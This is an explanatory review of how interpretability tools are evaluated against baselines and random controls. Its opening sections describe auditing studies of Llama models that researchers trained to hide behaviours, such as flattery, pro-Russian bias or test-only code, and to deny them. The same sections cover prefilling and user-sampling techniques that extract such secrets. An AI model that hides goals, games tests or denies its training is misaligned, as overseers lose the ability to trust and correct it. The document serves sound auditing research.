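A single target model can't show which tools work in general. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore made 56 targets from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russian interests in policy discussions, or presenting code as a complete solution when it only passes the tests. They trained half of the targets on conversations that showed the behaviour, and half on invented documents that described it. They then trained each target not to confess, using one of two methods, the stricter of which also penalised examples of confessions.

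The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess matched the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times on each target with each set of tools. Three of the black-box tools changed how the target produced text. Text completion made it continue a passage outside the chat format, user sampling made it write the user's next message, and prefilling made it continue a reply whose first words the auditor had chosen. In the assisted versions of these tools, another language model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the results.

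| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without assistance | 34.5–35.0% |
| Conversations collected by an automated testing tool, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The white-box tools included SAEs, steering vectors, activation oracles, and the logit lens, which turns activations from a middle layer into predicted next words. They helped on the easiest targets, which were trained on documents and had the less strict training against confessing. On those targets, success averaged 46.9% with white-box tools and 40.2% with chat alone. On targets with the stricter training, the tools lowered success by between three and four percentage points on average. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of target.

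The black-box advantage also depended on how the target was trained. Assisted text completion succeeded in over 80% of audits when the target had learned its behaviour from documents, probably because continuing a document resembles that training. When the target had been trained on conversations and strictly trained not to confess, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and most did worse than ordinary chat.

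Two cases show what each kind of tool can contribute. One target was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. With an SAE it succeeded in 8, after latents for AI governance and criticism of government prompted it to ask about policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 each with assisted prefilling and text completion. Another target gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find this, but with assisted user sampling it succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the target had been trained. User sampling makes the target write the user's message, and this target produced users who said they worked at Anthropic.

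Useful evidence often didn't lead to a correct guess. On the target that wrote code only to pass the tests, SAE latents pointed to programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. Agents given unassisted text completion never used it in two thirds of their runs. The benchmark therefore measures both what a tool can reveal and how well a particular agent uses it, so a better agent might change the ranking.

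The inputs may also have favoured the black-box tools. The SAE, logit lens and activation oracle tools read activations from 50 fixed, general prompts, while the assisted black-box tools generated varied prompts and could take hints from the agent. A model's opinion of AI regulation may barely show in its activations when the prompt doesn't mention regulation. A more closely matched comparison would run the SAE on the assisted tools' prompts and compare its latents with the replies. Sheshadri and colleagues did, however, filter out noisy results from the white-box tools and refine those tools on 12 of the targets.

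### Getting a model to reveal a secret

In AuditBench, the agent must work out what kind of behaviour to look for. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) removed most of this difficulty by telling the auditor what kind of secret the model had. They fine-tuned three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying having it.

| The model's secret | How the model uses it | What the auditor has to guess |
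|---|---|---|
| A word, such as "gold" | It gives hints about the word | The word, in one guess |
| An encoded instruction in the prompt | It follows the instruction | The instruction, in five guesses |
| The user's gender | It gives advice suited to that gender | Male or female |

The auditor was a small language model. In the main comparison, it saw a prompt that tried to make the target reveal its secret, the target's reply, and the output of one tool. The SAE tool had to choose which latents to show without knowing the answer. It gave each latent f the score

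score(f) = (average activation of f on the selected tokens) × log(1/d)

where d is the share of tokens in a large text collection on which the latent is active. A latent active on 1% of tokens therefore scores almost seven times as high as an equally strong one that is active on half of them.

Prefilling and user sampling succeeded more than 90% of the time on the encoded instructions and the user's gender. In prefilling, the auditor begins the target's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and lets it continue. SAEs and the logit lens also helped with these two secrets, but less. When a model refuses to answer, it may not use its secret at all, and then its activations would contain little evidence of it. No tool worked well on the secret word. Prefilling did better once the researchers also asked for the word in another language, because training had mainly suppressed the English word.

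The white-box tools clearly helped the auditor on ordinary questions, where the target's replies contained clues. When the researchers repeated this test with activations from the original model, before fine-tuning, the tools gave no benefit except a small one on the encoded instructions, which the original model could already partly decode. The tools had therefore detected something that fine-tuning had added.

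However, what fine-tuning adds to a model may be unusually easy to find. For an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the word and gender models without any unrelated conversations. This filled the models' activations with traces of the secret and made white-box tools unrealistically effective on the secret word. They corrected this by adding ten times as many unrelated examples.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran the same unrelated text through a model before and after fine-tuning, then averaged the differences between the two sets of activations over the first few tokens. Turning these averages into words revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, and steering with them produced text like the training examples. In a shorter account of the work, they report that an agent given this information far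 outperformed black-box agents at identifying what the fine-tuning was for.

This is a clear win for a simple white-box method, which needs only subtraction and no SAE. However, the method requires the original model, which an outside auditor may not have. Problems that arise gradually during long and varied training may also leave much fainter traces than a short fine-tuning on one subject.

### Comparing two models

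Auditors can also compare a model with a second one without looking inside either. When a company updates a model, for example, they can check what the new version does differently. *Position* counts this among the tasks that suit SAEs. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tested one of the SAE methods that *Position* cites against an ordinary language model.

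Both methods compared two models' replies to 1,000 prompts from real conversations. In the baseline, a language model listed the differences between each pair of replies, an algorithm grouped similar differences, and a language model summarised each group. The SAE method passed the replies through a separate language model with an SAE, chose the latents whose activity differed most between the two sets of replies, and described those latents. This method analyses only the compared models' text, not their activations, so the result doesn't show whether access to their internals would help.

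The researchers tested every proposed difference on 500 new prompts. They measured how often it applied, and how often it then named the right model:

frequency = (prompts where the difference appears) / (all prompts)

accuracy = (prompts where it appears in the named model) / (prompts where it appears)

A finding's accuracy and frequency can be very different. One finding, that a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice recommended harmful actions, had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4% (17 of the 500 prompts).

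Overall, the two methods had similar accuracy and frequency, and raters found their results about equally interesting. The plain language model described differences in broader terms. When comparing two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, it reported that the newer one used tables to organise information, while the SAE method reported more vertical bars and hyphens. Both were right, as the share of replies with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. In the financial advice test, only the plain language model detected that fine-tuning had shortened the average reply from 496 tokens to 68. The SAE method was better at finding details of wording and format.

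Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes a black-box method for searching for rarer differences. An agent writes prompts, sends them to the two models being compared, and tests its ideas for up to ten turns. In a comparison of two Gemini models, it found that one kept naming the heroes of short stories "Elias Thorne". When the two models were identical, it seldom reported a difference. The researchers also planted subtle habits in a model, such as indenting code by two spaces instead of four. The agent found these more reliably than an agent that saw only the altered model.

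Another method, *Diff Mining*, compares the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before and after fine-tuning. It lists the tokens that have become more or less likely, even on text unrelated to the fine-tuning. It requires these scores, which the finished reply doesn't include, but no activations or weights. Kempf and colleagues tried a related approach, looking for the tokens on which two models disagreed most, and found mostly formatting differences.

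The Kempf and Google DeepMind teams also examined the model that Cywiński and colleagues had trained to assume that its user is a woman. None of their methods found the assumption, but they did find real side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter and less detailed replies. Google DeepMind blames the test model, because these side effects were more noticeable than the behaviour it was meant to show, but an auditor of a real model could face the same difficulty.

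Prefilling had revealed this secret more than 90% of the time, but only to an auditor who had been told that the secret was the user's gender. In the replies Kempf and colleagues collected, the model never stated its assumption about the user's gender. Few of their prompts gave it a reason to, and even on those it seldom showed the assumption. They think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption, but they did not test this in their comparison.

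## Checking the method against random controls

A baseline shows whether a simpler method would do the same job, while a random control shows whether the method being tested would score as well if the structure it is supposed to find were absent. A method can pass one check and fail the other. An SAE might detect harmful requests less accurately than a linear probe and still have found real structure, or it might outperform every other method on a score that it would also reach on a network with random weights.

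In a well-known 2009 brain-imaging study, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in emotional social situations, and ran a standard analysis. The analysis flagged parts of the salmon's brain as predicting those situations, because it did not correct for the number of places it tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem and should test its methods on networks known to contain no relevant mechanism.

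### Random weights and random labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran such a control on methods that highlight the parts of an image behind a classifier's decision. They replaced the classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and checked whether the highlighting changed. It changed for some methods, including a plain map of how strongly each pixel affects the output. It stayed almost the same for Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, even when no learned weights were left. The Guided Backpropagation maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no trained network.

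"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" trained classifiers on shuffled labels until they got over 95% of the training examples right, which they could do only by memorising the examples. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits when applied to these classifiers.

Other methods were harder to judge. Integrated gradients multiplies its gradients by the input image, and a person could still make out the bird in the saliency map after the weights were randomised, even though the pattern of positive and negative values no longer correlated with the original map. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that integrated gradients and several related methods do respond to random weights when the multiplication is left out. The random control therefore helped trace the visible bird to the multiplication by the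 input image.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, raised a similar doubt about probes. A probe with enough capacity and training data can learn almost any labels, so high accuracy may reflect the probe more than the network. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control, they gave each distinct word one of the 45 tags at random and used that tag wherever the word occurred. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so the probe has to memorise them. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

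selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

| Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network probe's extra tenth of a point in accuracy is almost no evidence about ELMo, because this probe also learned most of the meaningless tags. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). It may be more accurate on the first layer only because that layer makes it easier to tell which word is present.

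Two papers complicate Barez and colleagues' view that high selectivity is a sign that the representation encodes the property. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the control task is less like language than it should be, because "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but its control tag never changes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control labels fell substantially when the probes read a randomly initialised model. Control accuracy therefore depends on the representation as well as on the probe, so subtracting it doesn't cleanly remove the probe's contribution.

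A control is more informative when it preserves a specific shortcut that the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict success from a model's activations. Success rates differ between positions in the text, so a probe could predict well from position alone. One control shuffles the labels among examples at the same position, which leaves each position's success rate unchanged. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, so they must have used more than position.

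### From one random network to a statistical test

A single random network might score unusually high or low. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore proposes analysing B randomised networks in the same way as the real one and calculating

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100 it is about 0.01.

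The researchers applied this test to BERT, a widely studied language model. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing by a large margin at every layer, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly initialised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than the random controls. The other layers may still contain the information, because the control measures how much the trained network adds to what random layers preserve. Random layers preserve a word's identity, which reveals a lot about its part of speech.

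In a third experiment, the researchers randomised only part of a trained model. They predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations that the places' names produced in Pythia-160m, a small language model. The embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before any further processing, already explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates. When the researchers kept these embeddings and randomised the later layers, the figure fell to about 38% by the last layer. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than that. The later layers therefore do contribute something to the model's representation of geography, but a probe score of 45% would not have shown it. Randomising the embeddings too would have tested only the weaker claim that training matters somewhere in the model.

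### SAEs on networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with the weights replaced by random numbers of similar size. A language model labelled 100 latents from each SAE. The researchers scored each label by marking tokens in short excerpts and testing whether the language model could use the label to tell which marks showed where the latent was actually active.

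For the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. The scoring method does not give everything a high score, though, because scores fell to near chance in another control, where Heap and colleagues replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token occurred.

The difference between the two controls suggests why labels can be accurate even in a network with random weights. A given word still starts from the same vector each time, so an SAE can learn a latent that responds to that word, and a label naming the word will be accurate. Heap and colleagues tested for this by measuring how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained networks, while most latents in random networks stayed tied to one or a few tokens. This measure separated the two kinds of network, which the label score had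 not done.

A high label score is good evidence that the label fits the latent, but the latent may be just a word detector. How much the scores for random and trained networks overlap depends on the model. For the smallest Pythia, random networks scored noticeably lower than trained ones, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference for a one-layer model. Heap and colleagues claim only that average label scores can't show whether SAEs learn anything extra from trained networks.

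### Freezing parts of the SAE

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE and left the language model intact. Their experiment with 3,200 known directions had given them a reason for suspicion, since most SAE designs reconstructed the data well but missed over 90% of the directions. Top-k did best in that experiment, and also on SynthSAEBench, where the known features are correlated with one another. There, the average cosine similarity between a true feature and the closest latent was 0.64 for Top-k and 0.31 to 0.44 for the others. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

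For real activations, they built SAEs that could not learn properly, in three designs:

- In the frozen decoder, the dictionary's directions stay at their random starting values. Training can still change when each latent is active, and how strongly.
- In the frozen encoder, the pattern that each latent responds to stays random. Training can change the threshold for activity and the latent's direction.
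- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction has to stay at 0.8 or more. The encoder trains freely.

They scored these SAEs on four measures: explained variance, interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. For interpretability, a language model used a latent's label to sort 100 excerpts, half of which activated the latent, so guessing would score 0.5. Sparse probing used the latent that best separated two classes of text, such as positive and negative product reviews. For causal editing, they replaced the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checked whether the model then placed Paris in Japan while still stating that its people speak French.

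The abstract compares trained SAEs with the frozen ones on interpretability (0.90 against 0.87), sparse probing (0.72 against 0.69) and causal editing (0.72 against 0.73). The table gives detailed results for BatchTopK SAEs on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. BatchTopK is a variant of Top-k that keeps the largest latents across a batch of inputs.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
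|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Each headline figure comes from the frozen design that scored best on that measure, and no single frozen design was close to the trained SAE on every measure. The 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder, which did badly at editing, and the 0.73 comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which was further behind on probing.

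Korznikov and colleagues' word "match" is also a little too strong for the results as a whole, because trained SAEs usually did better than the random controls, though often not by much. Across two SAE designs and three layers in two language models, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three training runs per SAE, these tests could easily have missed other real differences.

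### What the frozen SAEs could still learn

Whether these results count against SAEs depends on how much the frozen versions had learned. Interpretability and sparse probing scores depend only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. Both designs with a restricted decoder train the encoder normally, so they are weak controls for these two measures. The design with a frozen encoder is a better control, and it scored lower. Only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, and its probing score was 0.64, still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with any given concept by chance.

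The cosine limit of 0.8 is also looser than it sounds. A direction at the limit can be written as

d = 0.8 × (starting direction) + 0.6 × (any perpendicular direction)

because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training can therefore give a latent a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a feature that was perpendicular to its starting direction. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so this would be a very large change. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent being able to point exactly along a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. That is correct under their assumptions, but a latent can be useful without pointing exactly along the feature.

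They also tried stricter limits, including one that required each latent to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with its starting direction. Even then, a latent can reach a similarity of about 0.31 with a feature perpendicular to that direction. Probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68, while explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69. This supports their view that probing and editing scores depend little on how far the directions have moved. But the soft-frozen SAE still learns its directions within a limit, so its results can't show what an SAE with random directions would achieve. The frozen decoder tests this, although the version in the table drew its directions from a distribution matched to the real activations.

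The editing score is the average of how often the intended fact changed and how often the other facts stayed the same. An edit that did nothing would get about 0 on the first part and 1 on the second, for a score of about 0.5. In the other Gemma layer and in Llama-3-8B, every SAE, trained or frozen, scored between 0.48 and 0.53. One frozen SAE for Llama explained none of the variance and its probes performed at chance, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. The scores in these two settings show hardly any successful editing, so the tie between trained and frozen SAEs is very weak evidence that they are equally good for editing.

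In the Gemma layer shown in the table, editing did work with the trained SAE, which scored 0.72. The frozen decoder scored 0.55, which was closer to the score without editing than to the trained SAE's score. So learned directions seem to have mattered in the one setting where the test could detect their effect.

I therefore read the experiment as strong evidence against using these scores as proof of a good dictionary, but only weak evidence that the dictionaries are bad. Korznikov and colleagues also describe it as a critique of current evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. The evidence against the dictionaries comes mainly from the artificial data, where the right answer was known and most designs missed it.

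The two conclusions are easy to confuse, as the paper's treatment of Top-k shows. Frozen versions of Top-k were also competitive with the trained one on real activations, and the paper concludes that Top-k's success on artificial data came from the simplified setup. That may be true, but if these scores can't show that a dictionary is correct, they also can't show that Top-k has no advantage on real activations.

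### Random circuits

A circuit is a subset of a network's connections that supposedly carries out a particular task. Researchers test a circuit by leaving its connections intact and replacing what flows through the rest, often with activations from an altered prompt. The circuit is faithful if the output stays close to the full model's. A large enough random subset might be fairly faithful too, so researchers compare the circuit with a set of random circuits as a control.

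Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, compared each of four published circuits from small language models with 100 random circuits. One of the published circuits completes sentences such as "John gave an apple to" with the right name, and another predicts an end date for a war that is later than its start date. Both were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. The other two, which continue repeated sequences and fill in Python documentation, were more faithful than random circuits containing 30% of the connections.

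Removing each of the four circuits did more damage than removing the same number of random connections from outside the circuit. But when the random connections could come from anywhere in the model, removing the Python circuit no longer did clearly more damage.

They also set stricter tests, which two circuits built into networks by hand passed. None of the four published circuits performed as well as its full model. The circuits for names and years contained unnecessary connections. About 20% of the connections in the names circuit and 50% of those in the years circuit could be removed with little effect on faithfulness. The other two circuits passed the test for unnecessary connections. Of these four, only the circuit for repeated sequences passed a test of whether removing a circuit removes all the information the model uses for the task.

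Beating random circuits of equal size is an easy test to pass. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), each of the 75 circuits tested beat all 100 of its random counterparts. Following Shi and colleagues, *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) also uses much larger random circuits, which makes the test harder. *MechRL* (2026) also checks whether the circuit contains the parts that people had already identified and whether removing it destroys the behaviour.

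None of this establishes which of two good circuits is right. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of the same size found by the same method, and uses their behaviour on new prompts to judge which of each pair is better. For one set of candidates, faithfulness ranked pairs in the wrong order 24.4% of the time when the missing activations came from other prompts, and 46.2% of the time when they were averages, which is little better than chance.

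Redundancy is one reason several circuits can look right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the network perfectly, and so does one with only B. Both would beat an empty circuit, but neither is the whole mechanism. Intervening on the units shows what each circuit misses. For example, setting A to 1 while the input is 0 makes the network output 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0.

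### Choosing a control

The researcher should randomise the part that the claim is about and keep everything else that could raise the score the same.

| Claim | Randomise | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| A probe reads a property from the activations | The labels, within groups that share a suspected shortcut | How common each label is in each group |
| The network learned this in training | The weights of the layers in question | The architecture, the scale of the weights, and any earlier layers the claim doesn't cover |
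| The SAE learned when a concept is present | The encoder | The number of latents and how many are active |
| The SAE learned a direction that affects the output | The decoder | The same, plus the size of each intervention |
| These connections carry out the task | Which connections are in the circuit | Their number |
| This direction causes the behaviour | The direction, as in Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The size of the push |

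Next, she should list what the randomised version can still learn or inherit, as with the trained encoder behind a frozen decoder. If what remains could produce the score without the claimed structure, the control works as intended. If the randomised version could relearn the structure itself, she needs a stricter control. It also helps to work out what score an intervention that does nothing would get.

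She then repeats the whole analysis on each randomised version, including any search for the best layer, latent or threshold. Shuffling labels takes little computation because she can reuse the stored activations, so 100 repetitions are realistic. Training 20 frozen SAEs at 12 hours each would take ten days on one graphics processor. If she trains only a few, she can report the gap between the real and random cases on each measure and how much it varies between runs, roughly as Korznikov and colleagues recommend. If the gap is small, she should look for a measure that separates the two cases, as Heap and colleagues did by counting how many different tokens activate a latent.

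## What a win or a loss says about understanding

After a fair comparison and a suitable random control, a researcher still has to decide what the result is evidence for. When a linear probe beat SAE probes at detecting harmful requests, the result could have been evidence against several claims: that the SAE is a good detector, that its latents are the model's own concepts, that this kind of work needs interpretability, or that anyone understands the model. People who disagree about such results often have different claims in mind.

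### Four claims

The probe is the better choice for flagging harmful requests, so the loss is strong evidence against the SAE's usefulness for that task. It is weaker evidence against the SAE's concepts, because the model may sort requests differently from the people who labelled them. The loss also doesn't show that the task can be done without access to the model's internals, since the winning probe reads activations. A word-count classifier with the same score would have counted more against the SAE, because it reads only the text. Neither detector explains how the model comes to refuse a request, so the loss has little bearing on claims to understand refusal.

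| Claim | What a loss to a simple method shows | What a win needs before it supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The tool is useful for this task | Strong evidence against, if the comparison was fair | Equal labels, tuning and access for the rival |
| The tool finds the model's real concepts | Weak evidence against, because the task may call for a different concept | A random control, and evidence that the concept affects the model's behaviour |
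| The task needs interpretability | Strong evidence against if the rival used only text, and much less if it used activations | A good text-only method that fails with the same labels |
| Someone understands the model | Very little | Correct predictions about interventions and new conditions |

A win can come from something other than the method. Goodfire's SAE probe far outscored the prompted Llama model at finding personal details, but only the probe had labelled examples. Access to models and data can also produce a win. Google DeepMind attributes the unusual success of Jack Lindsey's interpretability team at Anthropic partly to good research taste, and partly to being among the first to examine new frontier models, with private data such as training transcripts. Just by reading transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind's own researchers found signs that the model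 suspected it was being tested, along with outbursts such as "My trust in reality is fading". A team that reports a discovery made with internal tools and private transcripts should therefore check what a language model finds in the transcripts alone.

### Why many losses together count for more

Smith and colleagues argue that if SAEs are eventually going to help with ambitious goals, such as recognising a deceptive model, they should already make something possible that is hard to do without them. Even a score slightly below the baseline's would have encouraged them if the SAE had reached it in a different way. They don't treat any one failure as strong evidence, because nobody yet knows which tasks suit SAEs, but they are worried that there are so few clear successes after so much work.

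In the discussion of the study, Nanda adds that SAEs themselves have defects. Some latents merge several concepts, and others stop responding to a general concept whenever a more specific latent covers the case, a problem researchers call absorption.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how weak results can add up. Suppose a tool that was a major advance would beat its baselines on half of the tasks researchers try, and an ordinary tool would do so on a tenth. Each independent loss then multiplies the odds that the tool is a major advance by 0.5/0.9, so after n losses

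odds after = odds before × (0.5 / 0.9)ⁿ

Starting from even odds, one loss lowers the probability from 50% to 36%, and four lower it to 9%.

The real losses were probably not independent. The studies of harmful requests, the 113 datasets, steering in AxBench and hazardous biology all ran their main experiments on Gemma models, so a weakness in the SAEs available for those models could have caused several of the losses. If the four losses count as only one, the probability stays at 36%. The assumed win rate matters just as much. Marks thinks researchers have chosen tasks where interpretability had little chance of helping. If even a major advance would win only a fifth of the time on such tasks, four independent losses lower the probability only to 38%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how often a very good SAE should have won.

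### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

By December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks. It now works on "proxy tasks", measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a goal for future ones. One example is suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness that it is being tested, since auditors will need to do the same with more capable models. A proxy task is suitable only if success at it would convince the researchers that they had made progress towards the real goal.

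The team spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity in its SAEs, which it now calls a significant tactical error. It was studying SAEs to find out whether they could give an interpretable account of any activation vector, but it learned little about this in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*. Nobody could say what a slightly lower reconstruction error meant for that question. The team learned much more once it tried to use SAEs for something.

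Disappointment with SAEs was only part of the reason. Newer models also do things worth investigating, such as exploiting flaws in their scoring, and most existing techniques struggle with long chains of reasoning and agents that act over many steps. Google DeepMind still regards complete reverse-engineering as one reasonable bet among several. Nanda was more pessimistic in an interview with Robert Wiblin. According to Wiblin, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead and sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

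One long-standing critic replied that this outcome was entirely foreseeable and blamed the field's deference to a few admired researchers. That criticism may be fair to the hope of fully reverse-engineering networks, but it is less convincing against all work on model internals, because difference-in-means and linear probes, which often beat SAEs, also use activations.

### A perfect SAE could still lose

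Marks expects that even a perfect SAE might not beat an ordinary linear probe. A commenter on the Google DeepMind study suggests one reason. Suppose the model's concept of harmful intent differs slightly from the researchers' definition. The commenter calls the model's version "schmarmful" intent, and the two might have a correlation of 0.98. An accurate SAE would find the model's version. A linear probe learns from the researchers' labels, so it can combine many directions to match their version, and it would beat the SAE even though the SAE had described the model correctly.

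The commenter therefore proposes scoring both methods on how well they predict the model's later behaviour, such as whether it refuses after reading part of a prompt. The model's own concept might predict this better than the researchers' concept. A linear probe could also learn from past refusals, so it would remain a baseline, but the test would at least measure how well each method predicts what the model does rather than how well it matches human labels.

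Nanda accepts that harmful intent may not be one of the model's concepts, but he still considers the large gap between the probe and the SAE a bad sign. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse on new kinds of prompts, which supports his view. That probe could combine directions in any way, so a mismatch between two definitions of harm can't fully explain why it did worse.

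### Marks's two inferences from a strong baseline

Sometimes a simple method does as well as an interpretability method that had looked impressive. Marks draws two conclusions from such cases. The first is that the task was easier than it seemed, so the original success was weaker evidence for the interpretability method. The second is that interpretability beats the alternatives on fewer tasks than people thought, which makes the whole field less important.

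How much a baseline's success supports each conclusion depends on the baseline. When semantic search did well in the auditing game, Marks took the result almost entirely as support for the conclusion about the field, because semantic search does not use the model's internals. When a linear probe exposed the stray full stops in a dataset of AI-written text, he thought the result mostly shifted credit from SAEs to another interpretability method, because someone had to read the texts that the probe gave the highest scores.

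He thinks that when an obvious method from outside interpretability beats an SAE, people should almost always conclude that interpretability is less necessary. He also doesn't count a probe as interpretability if researchers use only its classifications. On this view, the study of harmful requests is evidence about the limits of interpretability in general more than about SAEs. Anyone who accepts his defence of SAEs also has to accept this criticism of the field. Poor reconstruction and vague latents, by contrast, count against SAEs however well the baseline performs.

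How much a person should change their mind also depends on what they had hoped SAEs would do. Some researchers wanted SAEs to lead to a complete and accurate list of what a model represents, which they could check for anything dangerous. Marks agrees that these people have a lot to reconsider. He had always treated SAEs as a sophisticated form of clustering with a loose connection to the model's mechanisms. He thinks that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, a rough version should be useful already. Smith and colleagues set a similar test, although Marks disagrees with them about which tasks to try.

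He has in mind tasks where the data can't separate the wanted behaviour from an unwanted clue. Google DeepMind describes a project by Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang that deliberately put such a clue in every training example. The rules forbade any change to the data, which ruled out the usual baseline of collecting better examples. After several failed attempts, the researchers found that they could remove the activations for the unwanted concept during fine-tuning, so that the model did not learn to rely on it. Working with internals can therefore help in such a case, but the project doesn't show how often developers will face one, because the researchers imposed the restriction themselves.

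### Prediction without explanation

In the worked example of the "harmful intent" latent, better predictions counted as a sign of a better explanation. Philosophers of science have long disputed how closely prediction and explanation are related. In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued that explanations and predictions have the same logical structure, in which general laws and particular facts together imply the event. In a well-known counterexample, usually credited to Sylvain Bromberger, someone can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall.

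In James Woodward's 2003 account, explanation depends on what would happen if someone intervened. The pole's height explains the shadow's length because shortening the pole would shorten the shadow, while shortening the shadow with a lamp would leave the pole unchanged. A behavioural surrogate can be like the shadow, in that it may predict refusals very accurately from the wording of prompts without identifying which change inside the model would stop them. An explanation that loses to the surrogate on ordinary prompts may still be the only one of the two that predicts the effect of such a change.

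Google DeepMind makes a similar distinction between two kinds of research. When researchers propose a new method, they have to compare it with existing ones, since the reason to use it is that it works better. When they propose an account of some behaviour, they mainly need a prediction that could easily have been wrong. For example, the claim that a single direction controls refusal implies that removing this direction will make a model comply with harmful requests. Fine-tuning can also make a model comply, perhaps more thoroughly, but this would not count against the claim.

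In one study, Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin developed a method-free account of this kind by comparing a reasoning model, which writes out long chains of thought, with the base model it was trained from. They measured how much the two models' predictions differed at each token. The differences were concentrated at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsiders a step. The base model was fairly good at reconsidering when it continued from "Wait", so they suspected that it already had this skill and that the extra training had mainly taught the model when to use it.

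To test this, they built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model only decided when to reconsider. At those points, a steering vector made the base model go back. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. To support the conclusion, the hybrid should be compared with the base model alone and with the base model steered to reconsider at random points. Without the random version, the improvement might come from reconsidering more often rather than from timing. Whether some other measure would have found the important tokens faster matters little here.

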